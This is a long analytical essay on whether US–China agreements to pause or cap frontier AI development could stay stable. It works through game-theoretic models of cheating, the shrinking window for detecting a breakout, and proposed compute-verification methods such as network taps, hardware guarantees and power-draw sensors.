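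An agreement can do little to change how much a government wants to win, but it can affect how much cheating would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) bases an argument about stability on this. These guarantees would come from a proposed extra processor on AI chips, which could prove what a chip had been doing or stop it from running forbidden work.

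In their model, shared restraint is worth 1, winning is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Once one side's cheating comes to light, the other abandons the agreement too, and both race. If P is the chance of catastrophe and W is the first defector's chance of winning that race, provided there is no catastrophe, then restraint is stable when:

U × (1 − P) × W < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as restraint and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. A government would then cheat only if going first gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as restraint, 56% would be enough. (The paper also gives a level of danger above which even certain victory would not justify cheating. It prints this as 1/U, but by its own inequality the figure should be 1 − 1/U, or 33% when U is 1.5.)

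On this view, the best agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. That favours chips that report forbidden work over chips that automatically refuse it, although automatic refusal sounds safer. If either country secretly got around the block, the other's chips would go on obeying the rules while the defector raced ahead. Under an agreement based on reporting, the other side could respond as soon as it learned of the violation, which would keep the first defector's chance of winning closer to 50%.

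Aarne and Petrie therefore think that reporting would probably be more stable, except if a few hours of cheating could bring decisive victory, a case they consider implausible at present. They also acknowledge that reporting leaves both countries with many unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could start if the agreement collapsed.

The same inequality shows why the country in the lead might refuse to sign. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, a country with an 80% chance of winning an open race would have an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from restraint, so it would narrowly prefer to race. They say joining could still make sense for such a country, but with these values the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 17%, rather than 10%, for joining to be the better choice. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to bring the leader in.

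### What the two governments and their companies want

American officials talk openly about winning the AI race. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. VOA reported that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American technological lead with China. This doesn't rule out an agreement, but it suggests that Washington would want one that preserved its lead.

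Chinese leaders speak less about winning. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but a government could say that while racing, and Chinese officials reportedly dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic when they met American officials in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence, in rhetoric or investment, that China was racing to AGI. Roussel and colleagues describe a contrary argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and warned that an American pause would hand China "an enormous advantage". That is a good objection to pausing alone, but a company's roadmap is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if offered a reciprocal deal.

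The two countries would also disagree about what counts as equal restraint. A fixed ceiling lets the country behind catch up, while an equal slowdown keeps it behind. Suppose the agreement gives each side 1/2, as in the earlier illustration, but the leader would win with probability 0.9 if it cheated and the other country with probability 0.7. With K = 1, the leader would comply only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was at least 21%, while the threshold for its rival would be 12%. If the agreement instead gives the leader 0.6 and the other country 0.4, the thresholds become 16% and 18%. Some tilt towards the leader could therefore make the agreement more stable, because it holds only if the more tempted side complies. But Beijing would find it politically awkward to accept American superiority in writing.

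Company revenue makes restraint more expensive. AI companies could keep selling their existing models under a cap on training, but much of the valuation of a company like OpenAI depends on investors expecting better ones. If lost growth reduced the value of restraint from 0.5 to 0.4, a government with q = 0.9 and K = 1 would keep its promise only if it saw a risk of at least 26%, up from 21%. Companies can also use the rivalry to resist rules that have little to do with superintelligence. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt the US in the race with China.

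A company might still accept a limit that bound everyone, since a rival could not then use the pause to take its customers. This is probably one reason Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary restraint. But he has also written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think this phrase gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American victory. Chinese officials who remember it may wonder what would happen when the slowdown ended.

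### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the main assumption behind racing for superintelligence is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If so, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have built it in a hurry. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

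Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving the alignment problem would remove only some of the danger. Misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines could all happen even with AI that does what its owners intend. They also doubt that being first would bring domination. The leader might need to be far ahead, and a rival could catch up by stealing the model or keep the leader from pulling ahead by sabotaging its data centres. Racing also makes the other country more likely to race, so a government that assumes a race is inevitable may help to start one.

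These are good arguments against a crash programme, but they are less successful in showing that a government would keep an agreement. To account for the dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because a lone racer still gets 4 and mutual restraint still gives each side 3. They then lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, since domination may prove unattainable. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it still yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously and note that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case. They take no position on what a government should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

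Katzke and Futerman use payoffs that favour restraint much more heavily: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient. That follows if mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone, but officials who think the race can be won would reject that ratio.

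Their argument also applies only to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They also describe the United States as mainly seeking a general technological advantage rather than racing to superintelligence. An administration could therefore accept everything they say about superintelligence and still reject a low cap on training, arguing that the country needs better models for its economy and army.

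One of their examples shows how a cautious government could end up racing. In it, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They think a Chinese success would be just as bad as losing control, so they build because that seems less risky. An agreement would give them a reason to stop if it convinced them that the chance of China building it was below 10%.

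## How quickly would cheating have to be discovered?

Discovering a violation is of little use if the other government no longer has time to act. If China secretly resumed training during a joint pause, American officials would need to find out while the United States was still ahead, and early enough to restart their own programme. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time they would have and finds that it shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey the rules.

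In the model, a leader and a follower both stop making more capable AI systems but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to match the paused leader. The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart after discovering the cheating. The response window is the time the leader has to discover the cheating, and it equals the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs two to restart, the leader has 10 months to discover the cheating.

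### How long would a lead last?

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, for instance by adopting the leader's methods. Copying slows down as the gap closes and less remains to copy. If the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month, the catch-up time is:

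T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The full model also lets the follower's own research speed up over time. Copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

Nobody has measured these quantities. The lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses a six-month lead and calculates how much copying would be consistent with both that lead and a one-year catch-up time. The follower's own research is then very slow, moving only as fast as the leader's would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months instead of 12.

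### What would it take to deter a cheat?

Gan gives both governments the same payoffs. A breakout here means a secret advance that the other country does not answer in time.

| Outcome for one government | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries keep the pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1. Control over the outcome is worth 4, and the two countries split it equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma,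 and both race.

With monitoring, inspectors discover cheating at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing during a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better than waiting, which pays 0.6. A government will keep the pause if:

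e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to:

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring also costs each government 27m. Neither will join unless the pause, after paying for monitoring, is worth at least as much as racing. This requires 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.056

With a 12-month window, inspections need a detection rate of 0.032 a month to deter cheating, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Both governments would be willing to pay for this, though it would cost each about 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the agreement.

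### Deterrence without assurance

The chance of finding the programme within the 12-month window is only 32%, so 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. That chance can still deter a government, because discovery lowers its payoff by 1.5 while a successful breakout raises it by 0.7. With those payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about one in three.

But the inspectors would need to know how tempted each government was to cheat. Suppose one government secretly valued a breakout at 4 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of discovery, it could expect about 3.05 from cheating and 2.5 from keeping the pause, so it would cheat and probably succeed. Deterring it would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either side would accept.

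Many officials would want assurance as well as deterrence. Deterrence makes cheating not worth the risk, while assurance makes it unlikely to succeed even if a government tries it. A senator might reasonably refuse to vote for a treaty under which two out of three violations would succeed, even if an economist promised that neither government would attempt one.

Assurance is much more expensive. Holding the success rate of breakouts to 10% over 12 months takes ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, findings a month. That is more than three times the highest rate either side would pay for in the example, and it would cost about twice what the pause is worth. If both governments paid the most they were willing to, 51% of breakouts would still succeed. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper before they would pay for the 10% standard.

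Another approach is to start with a longer window. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong before the September 2026 summit, proposes setting the limit on AI by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The precedent is the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The essay proposes at least two to three years for AI, so that an overestimate would probably still leave one year. Governments could gain this time by permitting only less capable models, restricting chips further, or both.

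Even a three-year window would be slightly too short to make the 10% standard acceptable with Gan's payoffs, which would require about 41 months. The essay's plan is also politically difficult because it involves destroying at least the strongest existing OpenAI and Anthropic models. That would set developers back no further than the best openly released models, which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind.

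### Why does the window shrink?

In Gan's model, both countries keep building data centres during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months, but the speed of research doubles only every year because research has diminishing returns. The gap in abilities stays the same while both countries comply. But a government that starts cheating in the second year has many more chips than it had at the beginning, so it can close the same gap faster.

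Each window in the table equals the catch-up time, on the assumption that the leader can restart immediately. The last column applies the 10% standard to Gan's windows.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to hold success to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 0.27 |
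| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.40 |

Neither government will accept monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month, and monitoring at that rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. The window falls below that after month 18.9. Monitoring with more frequent findings could still deter cheating at month 24, but it would leave a government with about 0.70 from the agreement, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

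A treaty therefore can't rely on one fixed deadline for detecting cheating. Suppose negotiators promise that inspectors will find any secret programme within ten months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, the leader learns of it two months before being overtaken, but if the follower starts a year later, it will have overtaken the leader before the inspectors report. A long pause makes the problem severe, because five years of doubling every six months multiplies computing power by about a thousand, and Gan's equations then give a catch-up time of about one month.

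One solution is a short pause with a fixed end date, so that the leader restarts before the follower can catch up. In the example, a pause of just under 12 months would be short enough. But if the two countries renewed the pause after a year, the second one would have to last less than 8.6 months to give the same protection.

Shorter pauses also leave less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, a one-year mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either has built AI that surpasses the best human experts. Without this assumption, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a two-year pause.

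### What would make the agreement last longer?

The next table gives the last month in which the example agreement can hold under different assumptions. Each row changes only the assumption stated.

| Change to the example | Last month |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
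| Leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | Cannot start |
| Countries have equal abilities and computing power; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring can make the agreement last much longer, because the same gain from cooperation then covers the cost of more findings. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when the 4.2 months left in the 36-month pause are too short for a breakout.

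Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months, and with a delay of more than about five months the agreement could not start at all. The main example assumes no delay, which is optimistic because officials would have to believe the finding and decide what to do, and companies would have to reassemble teams and prepare a training run.

A pause is more valuable if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which lowers it to 6.8% and makes the agreement last almost seven months longer. This probably overstates the benefit. The simulated risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points, and each point adds about two months in the game, so subtracting 0.7 points from the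 10% would extend the agreement by less than a month and a half. There are still other reasons to want both countries to do safety research.

Agreements between closely matched countries are harder to sustain. A follower with the leader's computing power, but six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, so deterrence requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries have equal abilities, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan measures a lead in months of full-speed progress. If a decisive lead takes 12 months to build, the other country has time to respond and the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it takes only six, the agreement can't start.

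This complicates diplomacy, since governments usually find it easier to sign treaties as equals. American chip controls would allow more time to discover cheating by slowing Chinese research, but they could also make China less willing to sign.

### How much of this depends on the assumptions?

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and some of them strongly affect the result. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the last month would fall from 18.9 to about 12 under the model's formulas. The monitoring cost of 27 has no equivalent in dollars or inspectors, so nobody can say whether a real inspection system would be cheap or expensive on this scale. That figure also leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn.

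Gan's own simulations assume different risks from those in the game. In the simulations, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather stay paused than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be believable, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to become believable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. Fear of AI can therefore help persuade governments to sign an agreement while also making their threats to restart less believable.

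Gan's assumption that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the leader is also doubtful. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts with much stronger research and is still the first to surpass top human experts, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because the follower can use its better models for a cyberattack or to threaten the leader.

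The leader can cheat too, and Gan simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to discover it. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is a decisive lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If a decisive lead instead requires AI that surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed, the agreement still lasts until month 18.9.

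In the model, every alarm is also correct and made public. In reality, inspectors would sometimes mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one, and a government could find evidence of cheating that it did not want to reveal.

Gan's example also assumes that the cheating country secretly runs its whole national programme at full speed. A government would probably hide something smaller. With a tenth of the computing power, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 18 months instead of 12. Inspectors would have longer to look, but for something much smaller, and the model cannot account for that. Whether a small programme is safer or more dangerous than a full-scale one depends on how quickly detection gets harder as the programme shrinks.

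The exact dates are therefore less reliable than the finding that the window shrinks, and they don't tell us much about how long a real agreement would last. Gan proves that catch-up time must fall whenever the follower has some research capacity of its own and that capacity keeps growing while the gap stays fixed. This result doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it barely changes if AI develops half as fast. If the stock of chips keeps growing, inspections would have to become faster or cheaper to keep the agreement equally secure.

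### Would capping chips stop the clock?

If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, Gan's equations would give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months, rather than 12, because the follower would no longer gain chips while catching up. The example agreement could then last indefinitely, provided that nothing else changed. It still wouldn't provide assurance, because holding the success rate to 10% would take almost three times as much monitoring as either side would buy. A partial cap would also help. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, the last month would move to about month 40, given a long enough pause.

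Like the limits in the MIRI draft, a cap on chips would constrain AI less as methods improved. It would also have to be much tighter than the one in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year in the production of computing power. That is a doubling every six months, so this cap would allow the growth that shrinks Gan's window.

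The planners want more chips so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors. More chips would also let some progress during the agreement come from hardware, which governments can physically guard, instead of from new methods, which could leak to a secret project. But the author accepts that verification gets harder as the number of chips grows. To rule out 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors would have to account for 99% of a stock of 10 million, but 99.99% of a stock of a billion.

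If the agreement collapsed, the extra chips would also speed up the race that followed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, calculates that computing power under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes rapid AI self-improvement about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes a weaker effect, in which 100 times as much computing power makes research ten times faster instead of 25. If the figure Forethought uses is more accurate, the window would probably shrink faster than Gan calculates.

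Plan A would put the new data centres where their owners could not defend them. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country would destroy its machines as it left so the other couldn't seize them. It would then fall back on a smaller agreed stock at home.

The arrangement might also slow Gan's clock. A secret programme can use only the chips its government can divert without the other noticing, and chips in a data centre on the other country's border would be hard to divert. If all new chips went into such data centres, the stock available for cheating could stay roughly constant while the world's total increased. But each government would first have to agree to build its most valuable computers within easy reach of its main rival.

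## Can inspectors tell what a known data centre is being used for?

Even if every new data centre stood on the rival's border, as in Plan A, inspectors would still have to find out what its chips were doing. The same chips can serve customers, train a forbidden model or run small experiments with new methods. Inspectors could find out by reading everything on the machines, but no owner would let them, because the files include the company's code, its customers' private data and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copied them could run the model.

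Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check what a computer has done without revealing the data it worked on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious work. It reaches this conclusion despite some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work that the rules also cover.

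### Following one data centre through an inspection

If China declared a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, American inspectors would start by counting the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving chips identifiers that are hard to fake and tracking random samples from the factory onwards. The inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Cameras, seals and guards would then help show whether anyone had moved or rewired the chips.

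Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one possible system in detail. The chips sit inside a guarded perimeter, and everything they send or receive crosses a few monitored cables. A device called a network tap copies this traffic and turns each piece into a short string called a hash. Nobody can work out the data from the hash, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash. The Americans receive only the hashes, while the Chinese operator keeps the data and records which work each stretch of traffic belonged to.

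Later, the Americans choose some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside the data centre. These computers hash the data again to confirm that nobody has altered it, repeat the recorded computation, and compare the results. They can also check whether the model was on an approved list. If everything matches, the Americans learn almost nothing except that the records they picked were true.

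If the data is missing or produces the wrong hash, the operator has failed the inspection. If rerunning the computation gives a different answer, the record may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the result slightly. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that gets identical results from several kinds of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations.

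A matching result shows only that the work happened as the operator described it. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the agreement allowed the work, since an operator could truthfully record a banned training run and hope that nobody noticed.

Cankaya's system is also better suited to inference than to training. When customers use a model, their questions and its answers are small and cross the perimeter, where a tap can capture them. In training, the chips mostly exchange huge amounts of data with one another, so inspectors would need either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on its much faster internal cables. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya describes unsolved engineering problems with tapping those cables and recommends starting with a demonstration limited to inference. This gap is serious because most proposed restraint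 agreements would limit training. Checking inference would still help, because chips fully occupied with inference can't also be used for training.

### How many records would inspectors have to check?

Suppose a fraction f of the work records is false, and inspectors re-run n records chosen at random. If re-running a false record always exposes it, their chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

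If 1% of the records are false and inspectors re-run 300, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. That chance is the same whether the data centre has produced a million records or a billion, so inspectors could check a very large data centre with a fairly small sample.

But 1% of a large data centre's work could be dangerous. One percent of the 90-day run by 100,000 H100s described earlier would be three times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run. Inspectors could reduce the danger by sampling continuously. If 1% of records were false and inspectors re-ran ten a day, they could expect to find about three false ones a month. In Gan's example, 0.19 findings a month were enough to hold successful breakouts to 10%.

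Real inspections would be less reliable than this. If re-running a false record exposed it only half the time, the chance of catching a violation with 300 records would fall from 95% to 78%. Records also vary in size, so 1% of the computing could be in far fewer than 1% of the records, and inspectors would be more likely to miss it unless they sampled larger records more often. Smaller violations would also require much larger samples. If only one record in 10,000 were false, inspectors would have to re-run about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, even if re-running always exposed a false record.

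False alarms are also a problem. If one in a thousand honest records failed to match, a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya points out that treating every fault as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement, while routinely excusing faults would give a cheat an easy explanation. The two governments would have to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

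Inspectors also can't find unrecorded work by sampling. To detect it, they need to compare the records with an independent estimate of how much computing the data centre has done.

### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. The last task depends on finding hidden chips, which is a separate problem from inspecting known data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the task inspectors did worst, so excellent inspections of known data centres would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build.

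The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks if fully developed. It draws on interviews with 18 experts, but it is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been formally peer reviewed. It focuses on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit, so methods that can detect work on this scale might miss smaller runs that still break the limit.

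**Security features on the chip.** Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then record the chip's work and sign certificates describing it. Confidential computing lets a chip process data that even the machine's owner cannot read. The two governments could agree on a test, run it on a Chinese model, and receive only a signed result. These features offer the most detailed evidence because they record the computation.

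But both governments would have to trust the chips, whether an American or a Chinese company designed them. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined state. They note that a graduate student using a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. If the chips' security features proved unsafe, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates confidential computing as needing more research before governments could rely on it for this purpose.

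Inspectors can use **network taps** to check whether a data centre's traffic is consistent with its declared work. Taps can sit between individual chips, between servers, or on the cables in and out of a larger group of machines, as in Cankaya's system, where a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The inspectors' equipment must be able to read the traffic, so the operator has to leave it unencrypted or supply the key. Some taps could be added to existing machines. The most thorough kind would capture everything that passes between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware to make room for it.

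**Analogue sensors** sit outside a chip and measure its electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would compare the measurements with what the declared work should have required, and re-run samples of that work to check the declarations. If the data centre used much more power than its records could explain, it might be doing undeclared work. The method assumes that inspectors know how efficiently the declared work could have run, so a small amount of hidden computing could go undetected within the margin of error. That hidden computing becomes more dangerous as better methods get more out of each chip. Precise monitoring might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

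Under a whistleblower programme, employees would see some of their company's declarations, meet inspectors regularly, and have a protected way to report lies. Many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Governments could start such programmes quickly, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

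Inspectors can interview staff and compare their answers, which may reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose. Interviews are already possible, but no one knows how well they would work against a small group that had agreed to lie. Interviews and whistleblower programmes might well fail together, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can also tell them what to say to inspectors.

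**National intelligence.** The United States and China can already use spies, intercepted communications and cyber operations without each other's cooperation. A government can learn of a violation this way, but may struggle to convince others without exposing its source.

Harack and colleagues doubt that personnel-based methods could support an agreement by themselves, and would use them alongside technical checks. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but accept that these methods will weaken if AI takes over more of the research, since fewer people will then know what is happening.

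### Can rivals trust the same equipment?

An American monitoring device in a Chinese data centre might also be used for spying. If the Chinese built the device instead, the Americans would worry that it had been designed to miss violations. Testing the finished device would not fully reassure either side. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can't check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it.

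Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments build, guard and inspect a neutral data centre together. A Chinese data centre under inspection would produce hashes of its work, using either confidential computing on its existing chips or new networking equipment. When the Americans wanted to check something, the operator would send the data to the neutral site, where agreed software would test it without letting either government see it. The governments could use both methods at once, so that a fault in one would not ruin the inspection. Because networking equipment doesn't require the most advanced chips, the two countries could make it together in older factories, where each could watch the other.

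Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place an extra processor in a secure enclosure with the AI chip to monitor the chip's instructions and data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports, introduces the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building these parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the modules as still "conceptual".

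Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make a flexHEG acceptable to both countries. The governments could review an existing design, develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other, or put two processors in each device, one from each side, so that it would shut down if they disagreed. They illustrate the cost of this duplication with a hypothetical increase from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

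They would also inspect the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. By the same sampling formula, if someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who examined one device in every thousand would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, assuming they could recognise the tampering. Examining three in every thousand would raise that chance to 95%.

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on making advanced chips that both governments trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's system, China, the United States and a third party each supply their own computers to the isolated group that re-runs the work. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the group unless they agree. Both governments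 then have to trust only much simpler parts, such as the glass splitters that send identical signals to each computer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This seems more promising for the United States and China than a shared advanced chip, because neither has to believe the other's assurances about its hardware. A political weakness is that if the computers disagree, the inspection produces no result, and the governments have to work out whether someone cheated or a machine failed.

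### What had anyone built by late 2026?

In the most encouraging experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In one test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among permitted work. The program caught all of them, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

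These results are impressive, but the model was tiny compared with frontier models, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to evade the detector. The program also needed an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. If the recording was corrupted, the program could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson describes two other studies from 2026 that identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy in ordinary tests but did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, with detection falling to 43% in one case.

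A large data centre would also produce far more false alarms. One every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on only one false alarm. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large hidden training run would set off many at once, but someone still has to test this on a real cluster.

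Other researchers have tried to make forbidden work impractical rather than just detect it. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while small groups of chips can run a finished model by themselves. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limiting the connections between groups of chips affected training differently from running finished models. This might let a data centre serve customers while preventing it from training models. The engineering company Amodo has built a prototype of such a limit. Such a limit could suit a pause on training, but would be less useful under an agreement that allowed some large training runs and forbade others.

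Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, also ran a demonstration of confidential testing with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the testing code. Unlike a human inspector, who may remember whatever he sees, the code can delete everything except the agreed result. But the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how the technology would perform between rival intelligence services.

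No complete system had reached this stage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in 2026 that none of the main verification technologies was mature and that most of the promising ones had no working prototype. It estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of verification, and called that count optimistic. If so, the "few years" of serious effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind may have barely started.

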